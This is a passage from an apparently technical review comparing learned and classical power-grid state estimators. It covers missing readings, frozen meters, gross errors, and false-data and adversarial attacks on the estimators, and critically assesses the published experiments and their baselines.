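| Active power injection, 33-bus grid | 0.074 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

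On the 33-bus grid, direct prediction had the smallest angle error by a narrow margin, but its power injections were about three times less accurate. Power flow depends on small differences between neighbouring angles. On a line with a susceptance of 10, angle errors of +0.002 and −0.002 at the two ends cause a flow error of 0.04, whereas two errors of +0.002 cause none. Training a network to match each angle does little to prevent the first pattern. Flow errors matter because operators use the estimate to check for overloaded lines.

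End-to-end training helped less when demand varied more. On the 30-bus grid, it gave 22% lower voltage error than separate training when demand varied by 5%, but only 6% lower when demand varied by 20%. With the fewest readings and the most variation, the error was only 2.9% lower.

De la Varga and colleagues take pseudo-measurements from similar moments in the recent past instead of from a trained network. They tested the method on minute-by-minute household data from a day with large fluctuations. With live readings from only the substation and two lines, the RMSE was 0.0021 per unit on a 38-bus feeder and 0.0022 on a 123-bus feeder. WLS with all the smart-meter data would have achieved 0.0012 and 0.0018, so the missing data raised the error by about three quarters on the smaller feeder and about a fifth on the larger one.

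The experiment generously assumes that the method has complete smart-meter data for all the past moments it uses, which span the 10 to 50 minutes just before the estimate. If smart-meter data arrived hours later, the method would have to use older moments.

With live readings from the substation alone, increasing the window from 10 to 50 past moments raised the RMSE of the basic version of the method by 11% on the 38-bus feeder and 13% on the 123-bus feeder. De la Varga and colleagues explain that a larger window contains more moments whose few live readings happen to match the current ones even though the loads were different. The more cautious version reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

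Heavier loads also increased the error. When the team raised all loads from 0.5 to 1.2 times their nominal size, the RMSE of the cautious version grew from 0.0036 to 0.0096 on the 38-bus feeder. Part of this increase may reflect larger swings in the state, which would also increase the error of the historical average. The heaviest case was unrealistic, because the lowest voltage on the feeder fell to 0.46 per unit.

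### Inferring the missing loads

A program can infer the missing loads from the others and then run an ordinary power-flow calculation, instead of estimating voltages directly. *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* (Jacquod, Pagnier and Gauthier, 2026) does this with ridge regression, trained on 20 synthetic years of hourly data for the Swiss, Spanish and German transmission grids, whose models have 163, 908 and 560 loads.

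The score is each error divided by the standard deviation of the load in question, so using the historical average as the estimate would score 1. Lower scores are better. With the five largest loads missing, the score was below about 0.05 for the Swiss grid, which makes the method about 20 times more accurate than the average. For the Spanish and German grids, the score was below about 0.0000001.

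An error this small would be implausible on a real grid. It implies that the synthetic loads are almost exact linear combinations of one another, whereas demand from real factories and towns also varies independently. Consistent with this, the error rose sharply once about 12 Swiss, 700 Spanish or 400 German loads were missing, which left roughly 150, 210 and 160 loads respectively. The synthetic data may therefore contain only about 150 to 200 independent patterns, and the regression works as long as enough loads remain to identify them.

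The synthetic Swiss results are probably a better guide than the other two. There, reaching an error of 1% for a single missing load took about 110,000 hourly samples, or more than 12 years of data. With five or ten loads missing, more data didn't help. But fitting the model for the largest grid took only about 8 seconds on a laptop processor, so an operator could refit it after a meter failure.

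Jacquod and colleagues also applied the method to substation readings from the Swiss transmission operator, Swissgrid, taken every 15 minutes in January and July 2015 (fewer than 6,000 points in time). They report that the inferred loads were fairly accurate, and that the resulting flows had smaller errors than the loads and correctly indicated possible line overloads. They attribute the smaller flow errors to the error in one load spreading over all the lines at that bus. With four lines, each typically receives between a quarter and half of the error. This is useful evidence from a real grid, but two months of training data from one year include few unusual conditions.

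### False zeros and old values

The methods above can remove, replace or infer a reading only if the software has a sign that it is missing. If a remote terminal unit fails and the control system records zeros, the estimator receives a full set of inputs. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* tests this by setting every reading at a random 15% of buses to zero. The inputs already included large random errors in 15% of the readings. The squared state errors were:

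| Buses in grid | Embedded solver, no false zeros | Embedded solver, false zeros | Convolutional network, no false zeros | Convolutional network, false zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0020 |
| 14 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.0021 |
| 33 | 0.0023 | 0.0348 | 0.0007 | 0.0376 |
| 39 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 |
| 57 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 |
| 136 | 0.115 | 0.216 | 0.084 | 0.357 |
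| 300 | 0.126 | 0.327 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 1,354 | 0.193 | 0.444 | 0.585 | 0.086 |

The false zeros did little harm on four of the five smallest grids. On the 33-bus feeder, they raised the error about 15-fold for one network and 54-fold for the other. This feeder is radial, so a bus has fewer neighbours whose readings could compensate. The embedded solver's learned meter weights are fixed, so they can't single out the buses that have failed in a particular case, which the test picks at random. The paper nonetheless says that the solver can actively identify bad readings through these weights.

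The test is harsh, but a simple range check would catch the failure, because a live bus can't have a voltage of zero. The software could then treat all readings from that bus as missing. A false zero from a power meter alone is harder to recognise, because many buses really have no load or generation.

Old values are even harder to notice. Suppose the load at bus 3 of the three-bus grid rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but P13 stays frozen at 0.20 when it should read 0.30. WLS returns angles of −0.117 and −0.233 instead of −0.15 and −0.30. The normalised residual of P13 is 5.77, so the residual test removes the reading, and solving again without it gives the correct angles. The feed-forward network from the previous section would return the same two wrong angles, but it has no residual test.

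If all four meters freeze, neither method can detect the failure from the values. The readings are consistent with each other because they describe an earlier state of the grid. Only a time stamp or noise that has stopped changing would reveal the failure.

How quickly an old state becomes inaccurate depends on the grid. De la Varga and colleagues included a baseline that repeats the full estimate from one minute earlier. Its RMSE was 0.0045 per unit on the 38-bus feeder, about twice that of their method with its few live readings, and 0.0037 on the 123-bus feeder, about 1.7 times that of their method. Household loads change quickly on a volatile day, and a transmission grid would usually change more slowly.

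In the 300-bus test by Yildiz and colleagues, frozen readings sharply raised the weighted sum of squared residuals (J) after a small load change. After a larger change, they left weighted least squares (WLS) without a solution. Either result would alert an operator, but a learned estimator that evaluates a fixed formula would have returned a state without either warning.

### Which methods warn and which answer

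Observability analysis and learned estimators respond to missing readings in opposite ways. The analysis shows which buses the readings don't determine but provides no values for them. The learned estimator provides the values without marking them. The combinations in use or under study differ as follows:

| Method | Result when the readings don't determine the state | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| WLS with an observability check | Values only within observable islands, unless someone supplies pseudo-measurements | Yes, including which buses the problem affects |
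| WLS without a check | No estimate, or one that may be worse than the historical average | Only if the solver fails |
| WLS with learned pseudo-measurements | Complete state | Only if the software also checks the live readings alone |
| Direct learned estimator | Complete state | None from the missing readings themselves |

An operator could run observability analysis on the live readings alongside a learned estimator to see which estimated values are measured and which are inferred. The analysis needs the meter positions, the line data and the current switch positions, and it works with any estimator. If P12 were the only live meter on the three-bus grid, the display could show θ₂ as measured and θ₃ as inferred from past data.

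This mark would only be a yes or no, although inferred values differ greatly in quality. A missing load in the synthetic Swiss grid and a bus in the 118-bus grid with 95% of its meters gone could both be marked, yet the estimate for the load might be 20 times better than the historical average and the estimate for the bus hardly better at all. Telling them apart requires an uncertainty estimate for each bus. The check also misses false zeros and frozen values that the software accepts as live, because it counts those meters as working.

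## How learned estimators respond to gross errors

A gross error can come from a faulty meter or from an intruder who changes a reading without tailoring it to the estimator. A classical estimator can test for such readings and remove them. Most learned estimators lack this step, so their accuracy depends on how the trained model responds to a value unlike those in its training data.

### One false reading

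In 2023, Kundacina and colleagues tested their factor-graph network on a 30-bus grid with ten PMUs, which supplied 50 voltage and current phasors. Normal noise had a standard deviation of about 0.003. In each test sample, the team replaced one measurement with a random value. These values had a variance of 1.6 in one test set and 160 in the other, or standard deviations of about 1.3 and 13. The reference was the WLS solution from the readings without the outlier. The mean squared errors were:

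| Estimator | Smaller outliers | Larger outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 0.00948 | 1,600 |
| GNN with a saturating function | 0.00687 | 0.0239 |
| WLS | 0.00143 | 0.141 |
| Feed-forward network trained on outliers | 0.0000106 | 0.0000421 |
| GNN trained on outliers | 0.0000044 | 0.0000080 |

With PMU readings alone, the WLS estimate is linear in the measurements, so an outlier ten times as large causes ten times the error and a hundred times the squared error, which almost exactly matches the growth in the table.

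The plain GNN's squared error grew about 170,000-fold, to 1,600, which means its voltage estimates were typically off by 40 per unit, when real voltages stay close to 1. The network uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so nothing limits an outlier as it passes from layer to layer. This doesn't fully explain why the error grew so much faster than the outlier. One possible reason is that the outlier also affects the attention scores, so its message may receive most of the weight.

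The saturating function, tanh, limits every output to between −1 and 1. An input of 3 gives 0.995 and an input of 300 gives 1.000, so beyond a certain size a larger outlier does hardly any more damage. But because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, small changes in the weights barely change the output, which leaves only small gradients for training. The tanh network took longer to train and was less accurate than the ReLU network. With the smaller outliers, the tanh network's error was almost five times that of WLS.

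With the larger outliers, the learned estimator beat WLS by a factor of six, but neither estimate was useful. Both did worse than always returning the average voltage, which would have given a squared error of about 0.0027, judging by the variance of the voltages in the training set.

The network trained on outliers did far better. Half of its training examples contained an outlier generated the same way as the test outliers, so it could learn to ignore them. Its error was about two to three times the plain GNN's error of 0.0000025 on clean readings. A feed-forward network trained on the same examples came second, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the training data rather than the graph structure.

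This result overstates how well the network handles gross errors, because the network was trained on the same kind of error used in the test. If the larger random values were centred on zero, about nine in ten were beyond ±1.5 per unit, which is outside the range of voltages in a working grid. A network can learn to discount such values without learning how readings should agree with one another. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the network would handle a voltage reading that is wrong by 0.05 per unit, which is about 16 times the normal noise but still looks like an ordinary voltage.

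WLS ran without any bad-data test. A simple range check would have caught most of the larger outliers. Residual tests would have caught some of the others but might have missed the rest, because the grid had only the minimum number of PMUs needed to make it observable, which can leave some readings critical. Kundacina and colleagues call their outlier experiments preliminary and suggest combining the neural network with standard bad-data processing.

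### Several false readings

Kundacina and colleagues compared their 2022 network with Gauss-Newton, the usual iterative method for solving nonlinear weighted least squares, after randomly altering five neighbouring measurements in each sample. The network's mean squared error was 0.000128, about an eighth of Gauss-Newton's 0.00103.

The network had not trained on such errors, so this result is in one way more convincing than the best figures from 2023. The network's error was still six to ten times as large as on clean readings, depending on which of the two test grids the team used. The altered readings did about as much harm as missing ones, since the error was close to the 0.000149 that the network reached in another test, where the team removed five readings near two adjacent buses.

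The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes no bad-data test for Gauss-Newton. The eightfold difference in squared error is a 2.8-fold difference in typical error. In the 14-bus experiment by Kekatos and Giannakis, with one wrong current and one wrong voltage, removing bad readings reduced the error of plain WLS 3.5-fold. The missing test could therefore account for the whole difference, but the grids and errors differ, so this doesn't prove that Gauss-Newton with a removal test would have been more accurate than the learned estimator.

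The paper describes the altered readings as a cyberattack, but random changes are unlikely to remain consistent with the physics of the grid, so they would normally leave residuals that a test could detect. The number detected would depend on the size of the changes, which the paper does not give.

A third comparison has the same weakness. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* tripled the active and reactive injection readings at one bus of a 70-bus grid, with half of the possible measurements available. Plain WLS returned distorted voltages at several buses, while the learned estimator stayed accurate at most of them. The paper acknowledges that WLS normally needs a separate step to remove bad data, and that its own method has not been tested on several gross errors at once.

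This estimator resists a false reading because its embedded solver also tries to stay close to a provisional state from a neural network. Suppose that only one reading bears on an angle, and that the reading has a standard deviation σ and the provisional angle a standard deviation p. An error in the reading then shifts the estimate by

error × p² / (p² + σ²)

If the network's provisional angle and the meter reading have equal standard deviations, half of the meter's error reaches the estimate. If the network's standard deviation is half the meter's, a fifth of the error does. These fractions assume that the provisional angle is correct, but the network calculates it from the same readings, including the false one. The solver also can't distinguish a false reading from a real change. If the load at the bus had really tripled, the provisional state would have pulled the estimate away from the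 truth.

### WLS with both residual tests

Jolotia and Pareek gave the classical method, WLS, a better chance in their October 2026 bias tests by running it with both residual tests. They biased the readings at three or six buses by three or eight standard deviations. The snapshots stored for the pretrained models contained no bad data, so the models had no examples of these errors.

These errors are much smaller than the outliers of 2023. Eight standard deviations are 0.016 per unit for a voltage and 16% for a power reading. With six biased buses and a bias of eight standard deviations, the results across the three test grids were:

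| Quantity | Growth of error, WLS | Growth of error, pretrained models | Clean error of pretrained models relative to WLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage angle | 2.5 to 12.7 times | 1.8 to 5.0 times | 1.46 to 2.03 times |
| Voltage magnitude | 2.5 to 5.2 times | 1.3 to 3.5 times | 0.69 to 1.05 times |

The angle error of WLS grew by a larger factor than that of the pretrained models at every level of bias on every grid. But each factor is relative to the method's own clean error, and the pretrained models started with larger angle errors. On the grid where the WLS error grew 12.7-fold, the pretrained models' error was at most 5.0 × 2.03 (their growth factor times their clean error relative to that of WLS), or about 10 times the clean WLS error, so they were more accurate. On the grid where the WLS error grew 2.5-fold, theirs was at least 1.8 × 1.46, or about 2.6 times the clean WLS error, so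 they had no advantage in angle.

The stored snapshots probably explain much of the models' resistance to gross errors. The test states resembled those snapshots, so an estimate that stayed near familiar states was usually close to the truth. The test doesn't show what would happen if a meter failed while the grid was in an unusual condition.

Among the robust classical estimators, only least absolute value (LAV) regularly returned an answer, so the accuracy of the others cannot be judged from this test. LAV beat the pretrained models at one of the four bias levels and lost at the other three. Jolotia and Pareek do not say at which level it won.

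### Many outliers at once

LAV can cope with only a few scattered errors. In *A WLAV-based Robust Hybrid State Estimation using Circuit-theoretic Approach* (2020), a weighted version stayed accurate until about 5% of the buses had bad readings, and then deteriorated. The paper argues that bad readings that don't interact are rare in real grids, so this range covers the usual case.

*Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* goes well beyond that range. It adds extra noise to 15% or 30% of all readings, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the normal noise, or 0.03 per unit. The squared state errors on its eight grids were:

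| Buses in grid | Embedded solver, 15% | Embedded solver, 30% | Convolutional network with physics penalty, 15% | Convolutional network with physics penalty, 30% | Classical LAV, 15% | Convolutional network without penalty, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 |
| 14 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |
| 33 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 0.0007 | 0.0147 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
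| 39 | 0.0034 | 0.0033 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| 57 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.00001 |
| 136 | 0.115 | 0.182 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| 300 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.214 | 0.0014 | 0.0036 |
| 1,354 | 0.193 | 0.345 | 0.585 | 0.565 | 0.032 | 0.0085 |

When the outliers doubled, the embedded solver's error hardly changed on the 9-, 14- and 39-bus grids but rose by 57% to 98% on the other five. The paper calls the effect "remarkably marginal", which is true only of the first three grids. The convolutional network's error rose 21-fold on the 33-bus feeder and more than fourfold on the 300-bus grid, but fell on three others. More outliers shouldn't make an estimator more accurate, so differences in training probably affect these figures too.

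At 15%, classical LAV had a smaller state error than the embedded solver on seven of the eight grids, although LAV had no training examples and the networks had trained on data with outliers of the same kind. On the two radial grids, with 33 and 136 buses, LAV was almost exact.

The convolutional network without a physics penalty did much better than the more elaborate designs, and beat LAV on five grids. This is the best result for a learned estimator in the comparison, although the paper emphasises residuals. Learned estimators were also much faster. On the 1,354-bus grid, LAV took 3.6 seconds per estimate, the embedded solver 0.35 seconds, and the convolutional network with the penalty about 0.0001 seconds. The paper doesn't report LAV's errors on these grids with 30% outliers, so the table doesn't show which method tolerates heavier contamination better.

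A separate test in the same paper compared LAV with WLS on the 9-bus grid, with outliers in 0%, 15% or 30% of the readings. The median voltage error was about 0.022 per unit for LAV and 0.025 for WLS in every setting. Even with no outliers, the errors were more than 20 times the normal meter noise. Something other than the outliers must have caused most of the error, so the test is weak evidence about robustness.

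Noise with an unusual distribution is a different problem from gross errors, though papers often group them together. In the topology-aware study by Moshtagh and colleagues, switching from normal noise to a mixture of two normal distributions raised the angle error of a least-squares PMU estimator from 0.143 to 0.246 degrees, and that of their GNN from 0.027 to 0.035 degrees. But the typical error of linear least squares depends mainly on the size of the noise, not its shape, so the mixture noise was probably larger. When Jolotia and Pareek switched to heavier-tailed Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, every method's error stayed between 0.86 and 1.15 times its previous value.

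### Screening readings before estimation

A learned estimator can have its own bad-data processing. *Bayesian State Estimation for Unobservable Distribution Systems via Deep Learning* (2018) proposed testing the readings before estimation, using distributions learned from healthy data, instead of calculating residuals afterwards. The Wald test flags a reading z if

|z − μ| / σ > c

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that reading in the training data, and c depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms. At a rate of 1%, c is 2.58. The test takes very little time, so it can keep up with PMUs.

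Moshtagh and colleagues used this screen with their topology-aware GNN and replaced each flagged reading with its training average. They corrupted between 10% and 50% of the PMU inputs on the 118-bus grid. The errors, which the paper shows only in a graph, rose considerably without the screen but stayed low with it, even when half of the inputs were bad. On clean readings, the voltage error was 0.018%. The test did not include a classical estimator.

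The Wald test checks each reading separately, so it can't detect readings that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose, as before, that buses 2 and 3 of the three-bus grid each have a load that averages 0.15 and varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. P12 then averages 0.15, and the Wald test accepts any value from about 0.087 to 0.213. If P12 should read 0.15 but reads 0.20, the test accepts the reading even though the error is five times the normal meter noise. With all four meters working, the normalised residual would be 4.08, so the residual test would remove the reading.

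The screen can also reject correct readings. If the load at bus 3 doubles to 0.30, P13 and P23 correctly read 0.25 and 0.05, but both values are outside their usual ranges. The screen replaces them with their averages, 0.15 and 0. The feed-forward network from the earlier example then returns −0.167 for both angles, but the true angles are −0.20 and −0.25. The estimated flow on line 1–3 is therefore a third too low while the line is carrying much more power than usual. Without the screen, the network would have returned the correct angles.

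Replacing a bad reading with its average also ignores the other meters' readings. *Time-Synchronized Full System State Estimation Considering Practical Implementation Challenges* (2022) instead takes the replacement from the training example closest to current conditions, and finds that this works better. It should help when a meter fails under familiar conditions, but if the load has doubled, the training data may contain no similar example.

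In a 2026 study, Moshtagh and colleagues tested the method on field data from a transmission system. They found that screening and replacing bad readings substantially reduced the voltage errors at five buses with PMUs. All their other field results also relied on this step, so the reported accuracy is that of the learned estimator and the screening combined.

### What a fair comparison needs

Learned and classical estimators should be compared using the same information. If the learned estimator uses past states, the classical one should too, for example through pseudo-measurements or plausibility limits. Otherwise, a test can't separate the benefit of the learned model from the benefit of the history. Ridge regression on the same snapshots would help separate the two, but Jolotia and Pareek report no results for it with biased readings.

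Classical and learned estimators also both need bad-data processing. The classical side needs a test that removes bad readings and at least one robust estimator that actually returns answers. In *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems*, repeated detection and correction suppressed several bad readings on a 14-bus grid with little extra computing time, so speed is no reason to leave it out. The learned side could use a screen like the Wald test, or a residual test if a grid model is available.

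The test errors should differ from the training errors in type as well as in their random values. A network trained on isolated random outliers could be tested on a frozen meter, or on a wrong scale factor that makes every flow reading at a substation too high. The 2026 bias tests used errors with random signs, so they did not cover the last case, in which the false readings agree with one another. The test should also include correct readings from unusual states, because an estimator can appear robust by ignoring anything unfamiliar.

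None of the experiments meets all these conditions. Jolotia and Pareek come closest, with both residual tests, a working LAV estimator and no bad data in the stored snapshots. Their results support the limited claim that a learned estimator with a clean history can lose less accuracy than WLS when several buses send biased readings. They don't establish how large its error could be in the worst case. Sadric and colleagues say the main open challenge for graph-based state estimation is to provide worst-case guarantees that cover bad data, wrong grid connections and conditions unlike those in training.

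## How learned estimators respond to deliberately crafted false data

An attacker can choose false readings for their effect on the estimate, whereas a faulty meter's errors don't depend on the estimator. Such readings could mislead a learned estimator in two ways. Coordinated false data are consistent with the physics of the grid, so they mislead any estimator that relies on its readings. Adversarial perturbations are small changes to the readings that exploit the function a model has learned, and they don't need to be consistent with the physics.

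### False states and oversensitive formulas

Suppose all three flow meters on the three-bus grid read 50% too high, while the injection meter at bus 2 correctly reads zero. The readings are then 0.15, 0.30, 0.15 and 0. WLS returns angles of −0.15 and −0.30 with zero residuals, and the feed-forward network described earlier returns the same angles. A grid in which bus 3 consumed 0.45 would produce the same readings, so the error cannot be detected from the readings alone.

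*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains why the limit that Liu, Ning and Reiter proved for residual tests in the DC model also applies to the nonlinear equations and to learned tests. All the readings that perfect meters could produce form a curved surface in the space of conceivable readings. The chi-square test measures the distance from that surface, so it can't detect false readings that lie on it. A neural network that compresses and reconstructs the readings, then checks the difference, applies much the same test. Xiao and Weng also found, on grids of 14 to 200 buses, that such false data can arise without knowledge of the particular grid's model.

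The effect of an adversarial perturbation depends on how sensitive the learned formula is to changes in the readings. With the WLS formula for the three-bus grid, θ₂ = (−P12 − P13 + injection) / 3, errors of at most 0.01 in each reading shift θ₂ by at most 0.01. But consistent readings always satisfy P12 + P23 = P13, so a network could learn this formula plus 10 × (P12 + P23 − P13) and still be right on every noise-free training example. The same errors could then shift θ₂ by up to 0.30.

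Training on noisy examples would make the estimator less likely to learn the extra term. But such sensitivity is hard to find with ordinary tests in a large nonlinear network, because random errors in hundreds of readings rarely combine in the most harmful way.

### Neural estimators under attack, 2019 to 2023

*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the early experiments, from 2019 to 2021. Liu and Shu altered a limited number of readings and found that over 80% of the altered samples passed the bad-data test and that the estimates had relative errors above 10%. Tian and colleagues reported a much larger effect, which the review gives as more than tenfold in a table but more than a hundredfold in the text. Zhang's team points out that the readings altered in Tian's experiment no longer described a possible state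 of the grid, which may explain part of the error. Zhang's team also criticises the usual assumption that the attacker has complete, up-to-date knowledge of the grid, and doubts that some of the calculations could keep pace with live readings.

Afrin and Ardakanian (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the grid model or the estimator. Their attacker had past readings with the corresponding states and could overwrite the live readings. They simulated a 33-bus distribution system with real household loads and compared three data-driven estimators at 3,456 moments. They then checked whether the estimates correctly showed which of 27 buses without sensors had voltages outside the permitted range. The ranges below cover several versions of the altered readings:

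| Estimator | RMSE, clean readings | RMSE, altered readings | Accuracy in detecting violations, clean | Accuracy in detecting violations, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of residual networks | 0.00003 | 0.12 to 0.70 | 99.99% | 36% to 80% |
| Convolutional network | 0.003 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 97.16% | 71% to 81% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0008 | 0.03 to 0.23 | 99.49% | 31% to 88% |

The ensemble was the most accurate estimator on clean readings but had the largest errors on altered ones, up to about 23,000 times its clean error. The convolutional network was the least accurate on clean readings, but its error grew at most 17-fold. This may be because the ensemble learned an oversensitive formula like the one in the three-bus example. The ensemble's error on clean readings was about a thirtieth of the noise that simulations commonly assume for a voltage meter, so its training readings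 may have contained very little noise.

That explanation doesn't cover the nearest-neighbour method, which has no learned weights. It finds the past readings most similar to the current ones and uses their states. Altered readings can make it select readings from the wrong past moments, and its accuracy fell even lower than the ensemble's. The ensemble result also counts against the common suggestion that combining several learned models makes them more robust.

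An accuracy of 36% is worse than that of a program that always reports normal voltage, which would have been right in the roughly 75% of cases that had no violation. However, if the errors are in per unit, an RMSE of 0.70 means that many estimated voltages were impossible, and a range check on the output would have caught them.

The only safeguard was a chi-square test, and Afrin and Ardakanian limited the size of the alterations so that at least 95% of the altered samples passed it. The test's threshold was 65.17, which noise alone would exceed 5% of the time with 48 degrees of freedom, so the altered samples raised an alarm no more often than clean readings should. But the 95% pass rate comes from a version of the altered readings that left the ensemble 71% accurate, and it may not hold for the version that reduced accuracy to 36%.

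Two of the study's assumptions favour the attacker. The first is that the attacker has past readings and a matching record of states. The readings may leak, but the states would normally have to come from the utility's own estimator or a good simulation. The second is that the attacker can alter every live sensor. Afrin and Ardakanian left access to only some sensors to future work. They didn't include a WLS baseline, arguing that WLS isn't accurate enough with so few meters. The experiment therefore shows that the three estimators are vulnerable, but not that WLS with pseudo-measurements would have done better.

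### Effects on voltage control

Afrin and Ardakanian also tested what happens when a controller uses the false estimate. They added a transformer with an on-load tap changer, which raises or lowers the voltage in steps while the transformer stays in service. The controller changed the tap whenever the estimated voltage at one bus left the permitted range. If the chi-square test flagged the readings, the controller used the last estimate that had passed.

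In a simulated day without false readings, the controller made one tap change, which correctly raised a low voltage at 6:45 a.m. In another run, false readings began at 7:15, and the controller then made 74 unnecessary tap changes, which caused 23 voltage violations. Milder false readings led to 13 unnecessary changes and no violations.

The run with 74 tap changes used the version with 71% accuracy, not the one with 36%. In that version, the estimator missed about a third of the real violations and reported a violation in 27% of the normal cases. Moderate errors were enough to cause harm because many voltages were close to a limit. However, even a very large error has no effect on the controller if the true and estimated voltages are both below the limit.

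The controller relied on one estimated voltage at a bus without a sensor. A voltage meter there would have given a reading to check the estimate against, as long as the attacker couldn't alter that reading too.

### Coordinated false data on 118 buses

In 2026, Falas and colleagues tested a physics-informed network on coordinated false data. They assumed an attacker who knows the grid model and can alter power readings in one area of 10 to 16 buses. The false readings satisfied the nonlinear equations and stayed within residual limits. The network's 14,822 training snapshots contained no false data.

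The training loss has terms for active power, reactive power, voltage magnitude and voltage angle. Designers usually fix the weight of each term in advance. Falas's team let training adjust the weights by giving each term the form

½e^(−2s)L + s

where L is the term's current loss and s is a trainable number. A larger s reduces the weight e^(−2s) but also adds to the total. For a given L, the total is smallest when the weight is 1/L, so a loss of 0.04 receives a weight of 25 and a loss of 0.25 a weight of 4. This prevents a term from dominating just because its errors are numerically large. Another penalty keeps the physics terms from losing too much weight relative to the data terms.

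The researchers used two sets of false data. The second had residuals that closely matched those of the clean readings. The mean absolute errors, averaged over voltage magnitudes and angles, were:

| Network | First set | Second set, with near-normal residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | 0.0040 | 0.0068 |
| Fixed weights | 0.0064 | 0.0176 |
| Final adaptive weights, used from the start | 0.0117 | 0.0264 |
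| Earlier physics-informed network, retrained | 0.0140 | 0.0451 |

Over both sets, adaptive weighting reduced the error by 55% compared with fixed weights. Using the final weights from the start worked much worse, which suggests that the changes during training matter. The physics terms dominated for about the first 20 of 100 passes through the training data, and the data terms received more weight after that.

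The remaining error averaged about 0.0054 across all 118 buses, so it may have been considerably larger in the area with false readings. The study gives no WLS baseline and no error for clean readings, so part of the 55% improvement may reflect better accuracy under normal conditions. It also doesn't report how far the false states were from the true ones. WLS would have returned a state close to the false one, so that distance would have shown how much of the error the network avoided.

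The network's inputs make it doubtful that physics explains its resistance to false data. It receives only the active and reactive power injections, 236 readings for 235 unknowns. Almost any set of injections fits some state, so the equations provide very little evidence about which readings are false. The network's estimates stay near the true state mainly because the training examples resembled it. Those examples varied little, so an estimator that always returned the historical average might also have done well. Falas and colleagues didn't include that baseline.

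The same doubt applies to their earlier experiments in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, which also used only injections as inputs and had no WLS baseline. They falsified the power injections at one bus by 10% to 30% and left the other readings unchanged. The physics-informed network's error was up to 93% lower than a plain network's on the 14-bus grid and up to 76% lower on the 118-bus grid.

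### Training and checking for the worst case

Adversarial training exposes a network to altered readings paired with the correct states. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the best-known defence for machine learning in power systems. Yang and colleagues used a form called distributionally robust training for their unrolled solver. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Their method instead minimises

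max E_P[loss], over all P within a distance ρ of the training data

where P is a possible distribution of readings and states. The distance depends on how much the readings would have to change, while the true states stay the same. The network therefore prepares for the most harmful distribution within that distance.

Searching through all such distributions is impractical, so Yang's team replaced the limit ρ with a penalty γ on changes to the readings. For each example, the program searches for altered readings that increase the loss by more than the penalty for altering them, then trains the network on those readings.

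A case with one reading shows what this accomplishes. Suppose the estimate changes by k for every unit of change in the reading, and its error on the original reading is ε. Ordinary training minimises ε². The robust version minimises

ε²γ / (γ − k²)

as long as k² is less than γ. With γ = 4, the squared error counts 1.33 times as much when k is 1, but about 10 times as much when k is 1.9. Training therefore favours less sensitive formulas, which would remove the extra term in the three-bus example.

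Yang and colleagues tested the method on 200 samples from a 118-bus grid, with measurements of voltage magnitude and active power flow. In plots for a few buses and times, their network followed the true voltages more closely than three other neural networks did. The test is weak evidence for the training method because the same procedure generated the altered readings for both training and testing, and the study did not compare the unrolled network with an ordinarily trained copy. It also has no WLS baseline and gives no error figures for the test.

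Another approach is to calculate the worst-case error after training, as Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023) did in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance* for distribution grids with very few PMUs. Their networks used ReLU, so an optimisation program can represent each neuron with an on-off variable and find the largest error that any permitted combination of input changes could cause.

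They allowed input changes of up to 0.05% in magnitude and 0.025 degrees in angle, which matched the assumed accuracy of the PMUs. At every node reported, the worst-case voltage error was larger than the biggest error in the test set, so the test set alone would have understated the network's worst-case error. On a 34-node feeder, an error of 1% in any estimated voltage would have required input changes of at least 0.82%, about 16 times the assumed accuracy. That is reassuring for ordinary meter errors, but an attacker isn't limited to changes within the accuracy of a PMU.

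On a real feeder with one PMU and 642 nodes on the phase reported, causing an estimation error of 0.2% required changing the inputs by at least 5.4%. For 527 of the nodes, the program found no input change that could cause such an error, but an estimator that always returned the historical average would pass this test perfectly. Correct readings could hardly change the estimates at those 527 nodes either. That is harmless if the voltages there barely vary, but otherwise the estimator would miss a real change.

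The calculation's worst-case running time also grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The network for the 34-node feeder had only two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The guarantee applies only to the operating conditions that Azimian and colleagues checked, so a new load pattern would need a new calculation.

### Rare states and false states

Robust training can make a learned estimator less sensitive to false data, but coordinated false data can be identical to the correct readings from another grid state. To be right in both cases, the estimator would have to return two different answers for the same input.

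Supporters of learned estimators can reply that historical data help to distinguish a genuine state from a false one. If the readings describe a state that almost never occurred in the past, the estimator can keep its estimate closer to familiar states. The results of Falas and colleagues are consistent with this idea. The objection is that a genuine but rare state looks just as unusual as a false one.

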